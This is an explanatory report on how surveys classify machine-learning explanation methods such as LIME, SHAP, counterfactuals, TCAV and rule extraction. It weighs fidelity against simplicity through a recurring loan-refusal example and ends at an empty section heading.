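# Taxonomies of explanation methods in machine learning and the trade-off between simplicity and fidelity

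## What is explained, and what "simple" and "faithful" mean

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the study of how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of the work concerns machine-learning models, which are functions that a computer fits to examples rather than rules that a programmer writes. These functions can be enormous. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to label one picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). A printout of all those operations would be a perfectly accurate explanation, but nobody could read it, and any sentence that people could read would leave nearly all of them out. Gilpin and colleagues saw the field's main challenge as making explanations both accurate and understandable.

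*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the idea of explainable AI to a 1958 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy, and the abbreviation "XAI" to 2004. Interest grew sharply after DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme on the subject and the European Union's data protection regulation took effect in 2018.

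### One refusal, three explanations

Lending is a common example in this literature, partly because the law already requires explanations there. A US lender that turns down an applicant must send a notice listing the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, interpret the rules as requiring those reasons to reflect what the model actually did.

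*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in a current account. The bank refuses the loan, using a model whose only inputs are age, income and balance. For illustration, suppose the model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, the bank lends at 0.5 or above, and this applicant scores 0.40. The bank's model is the target model, the model whose behaviour somebody wants explained.

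One explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its influence on the output. If the average applicant scores 0.55, an attribution might be: balance −0.20, income +0.06, age −0.01. These add up to −0.15, the difference between this applicant's score and the average. The attribution depends on which applicants are included in the average. In credit data, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the leading factor behind a poor score can change with the group of successful applicants chosen for comparison.

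Another is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change. In the example of Günther and colleagues, the bank tells the applicant to raise the balance to $14,000. The applicant will naturally infer more from this than it implies. She might plan to save $5,000 a year for two years, assuming that being 34 by then won't affect the decision and that having more than $14,000 won't count against her. For some models both assumptions are false, even though the bank's statement is true.

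The bank could also fit a small decision tree to its model's past decisions and show her that:

- If the balance is $10,000 or more, approve.
- If the balance is lower, approve only if income is $80,000 or more.

This tree (invented, like the attribution) is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the target model and shown in its place. Unlike the other two explanations, it covers every applicant, but it is wrong in places. If $14,000 is the lowest balance at which the bank would lend to this applicant, then at $12,000 the tree predicts approval when the bank would still refuse.

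### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is how well a model predicts the world. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the target model does. For an applicant $x$, $f(x)$ is the target model's decision, $g(x)$ is the surrogate's, and $y$ is the actual outcome, repayment or default. If "approve" counts as a prediction of repayment, the target model's accuracy is the share of cases with $f(x) = y$. The surrogate's fidelity is the share with $g(x) = f(x)$, regardless of $y$. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, make the same distinction between "predictive accuracy" and "descriptive accuracy".

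An explanation can be faithful to a bad model. Suppose the bank's target model correctly predicts repayment for only 60 of 100 past borrowers, while the tree matches the model's predictions for 98. The tree is a very good guide to what the model does, even though it predicts repayment poorly. An auditor wants such a tree because it shows the model's mistakes.

A tree can also predict repayment better than the bank's model while describing that model poorly. Suppose that, out of 100 borrowers, the model is wrong about 20, the tree is wrong about 15, and no borrower is in both groups. The tree then misdescribes the model's decision in 35 cases. An applicant who relied on the tree would understand credit risk fairly well but have a poor idea of why the bank rejected them.

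Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured the gap between a surrogate's fidelity to a model and its accuracy on real data, using R², where 1 is a perfect match. A neural network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87. A linear surrogate matched the network's outputs at 0.92, which looks like high fidelity, but it predicted the actual costs at only 0.67. A plain linear model fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78, so the surrogate had lost the network's predictive advantage over a simple model. Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the richest and poorest tenths of the data. On the richest tenth, the linear surrogate matched the network only moderately (about 0.65) but predicted prices better than the network did.

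A surrogate can also match a model's outputs without matching its reasons. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, and a defendant would hear "because you are black" even though the model never uses race as an input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that an open language model can match another language model's predictions without matching which parts of the input drive them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's reasoning process. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They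 argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since a judge who reads it will believe it.

Attributions and counterfactuals don't make decisions, so their faithfulness can't be measured by counting how often they match the target model. One substitute is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and the explanation and tries to predict the model's output. Another is to alter the input and observe the model's output, but the result can depend on which alteration is used. For example, suppose a model rejects anyone with a low balance and anyone with a missed payment, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the balance passes a test that keeps the balance and neutralises everything else, because the model still rejects the applicant. It fails a test that neutralises only the balance, because the missed payment still leads to rejection.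 Shanklin and colleagues prove that two standard tests built on these ideas, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Simplicity and the two trade-offs

Simplicity is how little a reader has to take in. Researchers usually measure it with a count, such as the depth of a tree, the number of rules, or the number of features with a non-zero weight. Rudin cites the old psychological estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. A stricter standard is that a person can look over the whole model and work out its output by hand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls such models simulatable and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them that way. These measures describe the model, and only an experiment with people can show whether a given reader understands a five-level tree.

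Before making any loans, a bank that wants to explain its decisions must choose which model to use. A small decision tree is easy to follow but might predict defaults less accurately than a neural network. This is the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, and people dispute how often it occurs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, assume that on large datasets the most accurate models are often hard even for experts to interpret. Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off must exist, at least for tables of meaningful features, and reports that in a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset.

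The second choice is how to describe a model once it is in use. The trade-off here is between fidelity and simplicity, and doesn't involve the model's accuracy. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) reports that surrogates that follow the target model more closely tend to be larger and harder to read. Gilpin and colleagues give the example of DeepRED, which turns a deep network into a decision tree that is closely faithful to the network but can be very large.

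Evidence about the trade-off between a model's simplicity and its accuracy tells us little about the trade-off between an explanation's simplicity and its fidelity. If somebody shows that small trees predict defaults as well as a bank's network, the bank has a reason to replace the network, but a person the network has already refused learns nothing about whether a small tree describes that network. If the bank adopts the small tree as its model, the tree is its own explanation and has perfect fidelity, as Lundberg and Lee also note for simple models in general. This is called ante-hoc explanation, in which the model is understandable from the start. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training and doesn't change the model's accuracy.

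Post-hoc explanations can also ease the trade-off between simplicity and fidelity by describing less of the model. A local explanation covers one output and inputs near it, while a global explanation covers the whole model. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) therefore describe a three-way trade-off for local approximations between how closely the approximation matches the model, how easy it is to understand, and how large a region it holds for.

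The field uses its terms inconsistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions on "interpretability" and "explainability": that interpretability is a precondition of explainability, that explainable models are interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and that the words are synonyms. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) asked 15 practitioners and researchers about the two terms, and 7 treated them as interchangeable. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that need no separate explanation. This report uses the two words as synonyms and uses "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" for Rudin's distinction. Fidelity has even more names, including faithfulness, completeness, correctness and descriptive accuracy.

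### The methods that come up most often

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions about their features, and each path from the first question to an answer is a rule. The tree can be the target model or a surrogate for one. *ReasonX* (2026) uses trees both ways. For a refused credit application, it gives the rule that applied and the nearest rule that would have led to approval.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a local method. It makes many altered copies of one input, such as a text with some words removed, and records the target model's output on each. It then fits a linear model with only a few non-zero weights to those outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and presents the weights as the explanation. LIME is model-agnostic because it needs only the target model's inputs and outputs, whereas model-specific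 methods use the internals of one type of model.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, starts with the model's average output and brings in the applicant's features one at a time, crediting each with the change in the expected output. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. These averages are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint gain among players. The Shapley values and the average output add up exactly to the model's output for that applicant.

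*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) proposed the saliency map for images, which computes how steeply the score for a class changes with each pixel and shows the steepest pixels brightest. But a slope reflects only tiny changes. If the loan score is flat around a balance of $4,000 and rises only near $14,000, the slope at $4,000 is zero, though the balance decides the case. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) addresses this problem with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. The attributions then sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the baseline and the real input, a property the paper calls "completeness", in a different sense from the one above.

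Even carefully designed methods can disagree about a simple function. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and we compare the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, while SHAP, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be changed from their baseline values, splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

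Counterfactual methods search for the nearest altered input that gets the desired output. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a person with an income of £30,000 would have needed £45,000 to get that output. They favour distance measures that lead to changes in only a few features. The measure needs to be chosen with care, because when they tried a simple one on a model of law students' grades, the search returned fractional and negative values for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1.

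Concept-based methods explain a model in terms of ideas people already have, instead of pixels or columns. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). An analyst collects pictures of striped things, for example, and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell them apart by the network's internal activations. This gives a direction for "striped" inside the network. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

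### Agents that act in steps

The bank's model gives one output per applicant, whereas reinforcement learning trains systems, called agents, that act many times in a row. For example, a robot might start in the bottom-left square of a three-by-three grid, with a charger in the top-right square. The state is the agent's situation, here the robot's square. An observation is what the agent perceives of the state, which may be only part of it, as when a camera shows just the neighbouring squares. The robot's actions are moving up, down, left and right. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a number chosen by the designer, such as −1 for every move and an extra 10 for reaching the charger.

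A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, for instance "go right until the wall, then up". One run under this policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and observations. Here the robot moves right, right, up, up through five squares. The return is the total reward over the run, here −1 −1 −1 + 9 = 6. Designers often discount later rewards. If each step's reward is given 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the return falls to about 3.85. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. A different policy could produce this trajectory and still choose differently in the four squares the robot never entered.

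## How surveys sort explanation methods, and where they disagree

Researchers were sorting explanation methods into classes before the term XAI existed. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) classified methods that turn a trained neural network into a set of if-then rules. They graded the rules on fidelity and ease of understanding, the two sides of the trade-off. Most later general schemes sort methods by how they work or what they produce, without grading them on either quality.

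### Grading extracted rules

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on rule extraction. It dates the first method to 1988 and finds many more from the 1990s, followed by a decline and a recent revival. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers. The review also describes the 1995 scheme, which had five dimensions.

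Methods that explain a model with rules can be sorted by the form of those rules. Ordinary rules join conditions with "and", "or" and "not". An M-of-N rule requires at least M of its N conditions to hold, for instance "approve if at least two of these three hold: balance above $10,000, income above $50,000, age above 30". Other forms use weighted sums of features, or vague terms such as "high income".

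Another dimension, translucency, is how much a method uses the network's internal workings. Suppose the bank's network had only two hidden units, the small calculations between input and output. One switches on when the balance is at least $10,000 and the other when income is at least $80,000, and the output unit approves if either is on. A "decompositional" method writes a rule for each unit and combines these rules into "approve if the balance is at least $10,000 or income is at least $80,000". A "pedagogical" method feeds applicants to the network, records the decisions and fits rules to them, without examining the units. "Eclectic" methods combine the two, using some knowledge of the internals to help a rule-learning algorithm.

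Portability is whether the method needs a network with a special structure or special training. Complexity is how much computation the extraction algorithm needs. Gilpin and colleagues mention KT, a neuron-by-neuron method whose running time grows exponentially, which makes it impractical for deep networks.

The remaining dimension is the quality of the rules, which Andrews and colleagues divided into accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility (another name for simplicity). *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) still used these measures 24 years later. Rules are consistent if the sets extracted after different training sessions give the same classifications.

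Consistency and fidelity can conflict. If a bank trains its network twice and the two versions treat some applicants differently, rules that are faithful to each version must differ too.

Andrews and colleagues could grade fidelity and simplicity on common scales because all the methods they covered produced sets of rules. A set of rules makes predictions, so they could measure fidelity by how often it agrees with the network, and simplicity by its length. These common scales stop working once a scheme also covers heat maps and counterfactuals.

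*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) criticises an early scheme with these five features for overlaps, such as the strong dependence between the expressive power of the rules and their quality. For example, "at least five of these ten conditions" is a single M-of-N rule, but writing it with "and" alone takes 252 rules, one for each way of choosing five conditions from ten. A method that allows M-of-N rules will therefore score far better on a count of rules, although the single rule may not be easier to follow to the same degree.

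Later surveys of rule extraction mostly sorted papers by translucency alone, according to El Mekkaoui and colleagues. Individual papers still measured fidelity, but surveys no longer used it to classify methods.

Surveys disagree about how the older terms "translucency" and "portability" correspond to newer ones. El Mekkaoui and colleagues first match translucency to the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods, and portability to the distinction between post-hoc and built-in ones. Later in the review, they describe portability as a special case of the agnostic-specific distinction. Schwalbe and Finzel treat the two terms as names for one property. But a method can be portable in the sense that it ignores a network's internals, yet not portable in the sense that it depends on special training. For example, a bank could train its network with a penalty that makes small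 trees fit it better, and then fit a tree using only the network's inputs and outputs.

The meaning of "local" has also changed. *Extracting comprehensible models from trained neural networks*, one of the older surveys that El Mekkaoui and colleagues list, used "global" for pedagogical methods and "local" for methods that look at individual units. Today a method can be called local whether or not it looks inside the model.

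### Four general schemes

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, sorted methods mainly by the problem they solve. A black box, in their usage, is a system that hides its internal logic from the user. They distinguish four problems, which the bank could face in these forms:

- **Model explanation:** describe the whole logic of the lending model, for example with a surrogate tree.
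- **Outcome explanation:** give the reasons for one refusal.
- **Black-box inspection:** produce a picture of how the model behaves, such as a plot of the average score as the balance rises.
- **Transparent design:** build a lending model that people can understand in the first place.

They then subdivide the methods by type of explanation, black box and data. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) later reorganized this taxonomy by data type.

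Guidotti and colleagues define an explanation as an interface that is both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. This definition covers both sides of the trade-off, but none of the four features they use to sort methods records fidelity or simplicity. They also thought the right level of simplicity depended on how much time the reader has. Someone facing a disaster needs a simple explanation, while a loan procedure allows time for a longer one. None of the work they reviewed included real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation, and some of it used model size as a stand-in for complexity.

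Gilpin and colleagues instead sorted methods by what they explain. They covered only deep networks because the whole literature was too large to review. Some methods explain a network's processing, meaning why a particular input leads to a particular output. Others explain its representations, meaning what information the network contains. Gilpin and colleagues compare the first to tracing the steps of a running program and the second to examining its data structures. A third class contains networks designed to produce their own explanations, such as one trained to write a "because" sentence along with its answer.

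They suggest different tests for each class, since a method that shows what a neuron detects can't be scored by its agreement with the network's outputs. They also argue that researchers should judge a method along the whole curve from the simplest description to the most complete, rather than at a single level of detail. This is easiest for surrogates, because anyone can run a surrogate, compare its outputs with the original model's and count its parts.

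Murdoch and colleagues used only two main classes, post-hoc and "model-based", their name for ante-hoc. They also proposed three criteria for choosing a method: predictive accuracy and descriptive accuracy, both described earlier, and relevance, which means giving a particular audience insight into a particular problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same genomics model, and these interpretations can all be consistent with one another. Relevance can also determine which kind of accuracy matters more. In a fairness audit, for example, it may be descriptive accuracy.

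In their scheme, simplicity is a way to make a model easier to describe. A sparse model, for example, has few non-zero parameters. They warn against interpreting those parameters if small changes in the data would produce a different set. They drew their examples from a search they call non-exhaustive, so the paper shows how to apply the criteria but not how often published methods meet them.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Arrieta and colleagues (2020), is a long and widely used collection of methods. It first separates ante-hoc from post-hoc methods, then model-agnostic from model-specific ones, and below that uses four main classes: explanation by simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. One method can easily belong to all four, because the class names describe different kinds of thing. Simplification is something a method does, feature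 relevance and visual explanations are things it produces, and "local" refers to how much of the model it covers.

### Speith's comparison of eleven taxonomies

By 2022 there were many taxonomies of explanation methods to choose from. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) knew of six from 2021 alone and compared eleven papers published between 2019 and 2021. Speith picked papers that seemed representative and says the review was not systematic, so it can show that taxonomies conflict but not how often.

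Speith found four approaches to building a taxonomy. One, the functioning-based approach, sorts methods by how they get information out of a model. Samek and Müller (2019), for example, distinguish methods that alter the input slightly ("local perturbations"), methods that exploit the model's structure, for instance by computing gradients, and "meta-explanations", which combine explanations from other methods. Another, the result-based approach, sorts methods by what they produce. McDermid and colleagues (2021) use the categories feature importance, surrogate models and examples. Speith thinks the functioning-based approach suits people who develop methods, and the result-based approach suits people choosing a method for an application, who usually know what kind of explanation their users need.

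Five of the eleven papers use the conceptual approach, which classifies each method along several separate dimensions. Four more, including the one by Arrieta and colleagues, use a mixed approach, with general distinctions at the top and a mix of functions, results and concepts at the bottom. The functioning-based and result-based approaches are used by one paper each, so they are better understood as descriptions of those papers than as established schools.

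Speith recommends the mixed approach as the best for people new to the field, because papers that use it combine the main distinctions and present many methods, but later advises readers to treat these taxonomies with caution because they wrongly suggest that their lowest classes exclude one another. This advice is hard to follow, since newcomers are the readers least likely to notice the error.

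Most of the eleven papers make three distinctions in some form:

| Dimension | Question | Usual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | When does the explanation come in? | Ante-hoc or post-hoc |
| Applicability | Which models does the method work for? | Model-agnostic or model-specific |
| Scope | How much of the model does it cover? | Local or global |

Applicability makes sense only for post-hoc methods, because an ante-hoc model is its own explanation. Authors usually apply scope to post-hoc methods too, but Speith points out that it can also describe a decision tree. A huge tree may be impossible to understand as a whole even when the path to one decision is easy to follow. Some authors also add levels between local and global, such as "cohort" for an explanation that covers a group of cases.

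The surveys agree only on these three dimensions. Vilone and Longo add the output format, which can be numerical, rule-based, textual, visual or mixed. Sokol and Flach give a thorough list of more than 30 dimensions, but Speith objects that a list that long no longer gives an overview.

### A survey of more than fifty surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel searched the literature much more systematically. They ran combinations of search terms in Google Scholar, scanned the titles of the first 300 results for each search, read the promising abstracts and followed up references. They found over 70 surveys published between 2010 and early 2021, and discuss more than 50 of them in detail. They collected the terms that these surveys use, identified synonyms and arranged the terms in one taxonomy. To show that the taxonomy works, they used it to classify more than 50 methods.

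Their taxonomy follows the steps of building a system that explains a model. The first part covers the problem, which consists of the model's task, the data it takes and how understandable it already is. The second part covers the properties of the explanation method, including its inputs, its outputs and whether users can interact with it. The last part covers metrics, which they divide by whether measuring them requires people. Fidelity and the size of an explanation can be measured without people, but people are needed to test how well somebody can predict the model after seeing the explanation.

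The search can show which distinctions authors make and that most surveys share a core set of them. It gives less support to the claim that this core is right, because the surveys aren't independent. Schwalbe and Finzel describe an early taxonomy by Lipton as a base for many later ones. They also say that their search terms and the field's current interests bias the sample.

### LIME under each scheme

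LIME, which explains one output with a small linear model, is a good test case for comparing taxonomies because almost all of them include it. In the table below, the classes for Andrews, Guidotti and Murdoch follow from their definitions, and the surveys report the others. The table uses Belle and Papantonis (2021) in place of Arrieta and colleagues because both surveys have the same four main classes.

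| Scheme | Class for LIME |
|---|---|
| Andrews and colleagues | Pedagogical, if the scheme is stretched beyond rules |
| Guidotti and colleagues | Outcome explanation |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Explanation of processing, by a linear surrogate |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Post-hoc |
| Belle and Papantonis | Explanation by simplification |
| Angelov and colleagues (2021) | Surrogate model |
| Samek and Müller | Explaining with surrogates |
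| McDermid and colleagues | Feature importance, perturbation-based |
| Vilone and Longo | Mixed output format |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | Post-hoc, model-agnostic, local; explains processing; visual; feature importance or contrastive |

Most of these labels are compatible. "Simplification" and "surrogate" are different names for the same idea, although "simplification" could also suggest simplifying the original model. "Surrogate" and "feature importance" describe different aspects of LIME, because the linear model is a surrogate and its weights are importance scores. "Outcome explanation" and "local" both mean that a LIME explanation covers a single output.

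Taxonomies cause trouble when they make a reader choose one class for a method that fits several. Speith argues that LIME could plausibly belong to all four of the main classes in the mixed taxonomies. It simplifies the model, scores features, explains one output at a time and, for images, highlights the regions that mattered. A reader who finds LIME only under "simplification" may never compare it with SHAP, which the same taxonomy puts under "feature relevance", even though both score features.

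The labels don't measure how well LIME describes a given model. LIME could fit a model almost perfectly near one applicant and poorly near another, and its class in each row would not change.

### Methods that land in different classes

The taxonomies disagree more sharply about other methods. Speith compared how five of the taxonomies classify seven popular methods, and the next table shows the four with the most striking differences. DeepLIFT scores input features by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passing the differences back through the network. A dash means the taxonomy doesn't classify the method.

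| Method | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Angelov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | Local explanation | Example-based | – | – |
| TCAV | – | – | Meta-explanation | Concept model |
| DeepLIFT | Feature relevance | Feature importance, perturbation-based | Leveraging structure | – |
| Integrated gradients | Feature relevance | Feature importance, gradient-based | Local perturbations | – |

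The bank's advice to raise the balance to $14,000 shows how a counterfactual can fit several classes. It is local because it concerns one applicant. It is also an example, because it describes an imaginary applicant who differs from the real one only in her balance and gets the loan. Speith would classify it as feature relevance because it shows which change in the input would alter the output. Belle and Papantonis label counterfactuals as local explanations but describe them in their section on simplification.

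Angelov and colleagues named the class containing TCAV after the subject of the explanation, a concept such as "striped". Samek and Müller probably named theirs for the calculation, which combines results from many pictures into one score. Gilpin and colleagues file the underlying concept vectors under representation, since they are directions inside the network. All three descriptions are reasonable, but someone looking for methods similar to TCAV would find a different set in each survey.

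Two taxonomies classify DeepLIFT and integrated gradients in opposite ways. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and integrated gradients gradient-based. Samek and Müller put integrated gradients under perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that exploit the model's structure, a class that also includes gradients.

The likely reason is that each method has features of both categories. Integrated gradients computes slopes, which requires access to the network's internals, but it does so at a series of altered inputs between the baseline and the real one. DeepLIFT compares the real input with a reference input, which resembles a perturbation, but it works by passing values back through the network's layers. Either method can be classified as perturbation-based by its inputs or structure-based by its calculation, and the two taxonomies apply these criteria to different methods.

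That swap could mislead someone choosing a method. Many people associate perturbation with methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs, like LIME. A bank that can query a licensed model but not see inside it might pick integrated gradients from the "local perturbations" class, then find that it can't compute the gradients the method needs.

These comparisons rest on few cases. Speith's table of seven methods and five taxonomies has 35 possible entries, but ten are blank, and only LIME has an entry in all five taxonomies. The claim that taxonomies completely disagree about counterfactuals, for example, is based on two entries. Still, two careful surveys that give the same pair of methods opposite labels are enough to show that the classes don't have clear boundaries.

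### Why the classes conflict

One cause is that authors put overlapping classes side by side. Speith notes that only Minh and colleagues, who proposed one of the four mixed taxonomies, say explicitly that a method can belong to several classes. In the other three, a tree diagram with four boxes on one level gives the impression that each method belongs in only one.

Surveys also disagree because some classify methods by a mixture of how they work and what they produce. An analyst can build a surrogate by altering inputs, as LIME does, or by reading rules off a network's units. Altering inputs can also produce a heat map or a counterfactual. A taxonomy with a single list of classes has to sort each method by either its technique or its result, and may not use the same criterion for every method.

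Some taxonomies also rule out combinations of properties that existing methods have. Angelov and colleagues, like Belle and Papantonis, list visual and local explanations only under model-agnostic methods. Speith objects that gradient methods use a model's internals and often produce a heat map for one image, which makes them model-specific, visual and local.

Even where surveys use the same classes, their terms can be confusing. Several authors call ante-hoc models "transparent", but a deep network whose weights are all public is also transparent in the ordinary sense, even though nobody can understand it by reading them. "Completeness" is more confusing because Gilpin and colleagues use it for fidelity, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues use it for the share of inputs that the extracted rules cover. A set of rules could be complete in the second sense but not the first if it covered every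 applicant but was wrong about half of them.

### Three proposed remedies

Speith proposes a taxonomy, a database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them. The taxonomy keeps stage, applicability and scope, and adds dimensions for functioning, result and output format. A method can have more than one value on a dimension. LIME's result, for example, is both a surrogate and feature importance, so LIME no longer has to be classed under only one of them.

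Giving a method more than one label works well for LIME but less well for the other hard cases. Labeling both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT as "perturbations" and "structure leveraging" would end the contradiction, but they would then share that combination with each other and many other methods, so it would not help readers tell them apart. Speith puts counterfactuals and TCAV together under feature relevance, then concedes that they examine very different things and suggests subclasses. Counterfactuals also fit the class awkwardly because the advice to raise the balance gives no score for age or income, which an applicant would expect from an explanation of which features mattered.

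The taxonomy by Schwalbe and Finzel, whose journal version appeared in 2023, offers a partial test of whether separate dimensions produce agreement. It too treats scope, applicability, form of presentation and type of explanation separately. Five methods have a label for presentation both there and in the taxonomy by Vilone and Longo. The labels match for two, integrated gradients and a heat-map method called LRP. For the other three they differ:

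| Method | Schwalbe and Finzel | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Visual | Mixed |
| SHAP | Visual | Numerical |
| TCAV | Visual | Numerical |

Surveys can label SHAP's output as numerical or visual, and both labels are right, because SHAP computes numbers that people usually see as a chart. So surveys can disagree even about presentation, which should be one of the easiest properties to agree on because anyone can look at the output. Separating the dimensions removes conflicts between different aspects of a method, but not conflicts that arise when surveys apply the same dimension differently. Five methods are too few to say how common the second kind of conflict is.

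A database would let people search for methods by property, for example all model-agnostic methods that produce pictures. Sokol and Flach had already proposed "fact sheets" that describe a method on their 30 or more dimensions. In rule extraction, El Mekkaoui and colleagues have built an online browser for the literature they reviewed, which is close to what Speith wanted. Their field is narrow enough to make this manageable. A general database would reproduce the disagreements described above unless its editors published a definition for each label and applied it to every method themselves.

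The decision tree would lead a user through questions such as whether the system already exists or somebody could still design it to be understandable, and whether the user wants to know about one decision or all of them. Speith took the idea from Arya and colleagues, who built a taxonomy from the questions a developer might ask and a software toolkit with eight methods. Unlike theirs, Speith's tree could repeat a question on different branches, and there could be separate trees for areas where lives are at stake.

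Such a tree would help the bank reject unsuitable methods. The bank's model is already in use, and the applicant is asking about one refusal and wants to know what to change, so the tree would probably lead to a counterfactual. It couldn't show the bank which false conclusions she might draw from the counterfactual, because those depend on the bank's model and her plans, which aren't properties of counterfactual methods in general.

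Speith also suggests taxonomies for particular fields and audiences, and mentions existing ones for medicine and for computational pathology, the analysis of tissue images by computer. Other surveys cover recommendation systems, language processing and reinforcement learning. Psychologists and philosophers might prefer to sort methods by the type of explanation people receive. Speith cites Tim Miller, who reviewed research on how people explain things to one another. Miller concluded that explanations should say why one thing happened instead of another, select a few causes, avoid probabilities and suit the listener's background. Few of the classes above correspond to these properties. Counterfactuals come closest, because they contrast what happened with an alternative.

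Narrower schemes can keep information that general ones lose. El Mekkaoui and colleagues added the modern distinctions to the 1995 scheme by Andrews and colleagues and kept fidelity and the size of the rule set among its dimensions. Both schemes can include these dimensions because every method they cover produces rules.

### Do the schemes record fidelity or simplicity?

The schemes differ in whether they treat fidelity and simplicity as part of the classification, as criteria discussed alongside it, or not at all.

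| Scheme | Main basis for the classes | Fidelity | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and colleagues | Five properties of rule extraction | A graded quality | A graded quality |
| Guidotti and colleagues | The problem solved | Defined, but not used to sort | Defined, but not used to sort |
| Gilpin and colleagues | What the explanation is about | A suggested test, varying by class | Discussed as half of a trade-off |
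| Murdoch and colleagues | Model-based or post-hoc | A criterion for choosing | A means to understandable models |
| Arrieta and colleagues | Stage, applicability and type | No class for it | No class for it |
| Speith | Six or more dimensions | Suggested as a later addition | No dimension for it |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | Problem, method and metrics | A metric | Several metrics |

The last row needs a qualification. Schwalbe and Finzel list fidelity and complexity as separate metrics, and they describe a "fidelity-interpretability trade-off", in which simpler explanations usually lose fidelity because they miss unusual cases. But their table classifying more than 50 methods has columns for the task, the model access needed, the scope and the kind of output, and none for fidelity or complexity. A reader therefore can't use the table to judge which of two methods gives better explanations.

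The columns for fidelity and simplicity are missing for good reason, since fidelity isn't a fixed property of a method and simplicity is often a setting. If a bank fits a five-level tree to a model that mostly follows two thresholds, the tree may match nearly every decision, but the same procedure applied to an image classifier may match far fewer. A LIME user decides how many features may have non-zero weights, so the method could give three reasons or thirty. A fair table entry would need to include the target model, the data and the size of the explanation. Ideally, it would also report fidelity at several sizes, which is the curve that Gilpin and colleagues wanted.

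Some authors grade whole classes of explanation methods. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) rates local explanations as more faithful than global ones, and extracted rules as highly clear because people can read them unambiguously. It notes that it is hard to say when a set of rules is "small enough", since that depends on whether the reader is an expert. The comparison between local and global is plausible for explanations of equal size, because describing a small region leaves less to get wrong, but it doesn't always hold. A local linear model can fit badly where the target model changes abruptly, while a global tree can fit a simple model perfectly.

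Speith suggests grading methods by fidelity too, and expects model-specific methods to do better than model-agnostic ones because they use the model's internals. Access to the internals removes some guesswork, but it doesn't ensure a faithful explanation. A saliency map uses the model's exact slopes, but it can miss a decisive balance where the score is flat, as in the earlier loan example. A model-agnostic method that tried a balance of $14,000 would reveal the balance's influence.

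Ante-hoc is the only class in these schemes that guarantees fidelity by definition, but it doesn't guarantee simplicity. Speith points out that a rule-based model with enough rules becomes a black box itself and may then need a post-hoc method to explain it.

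## The trade-off written as an optimisation problem

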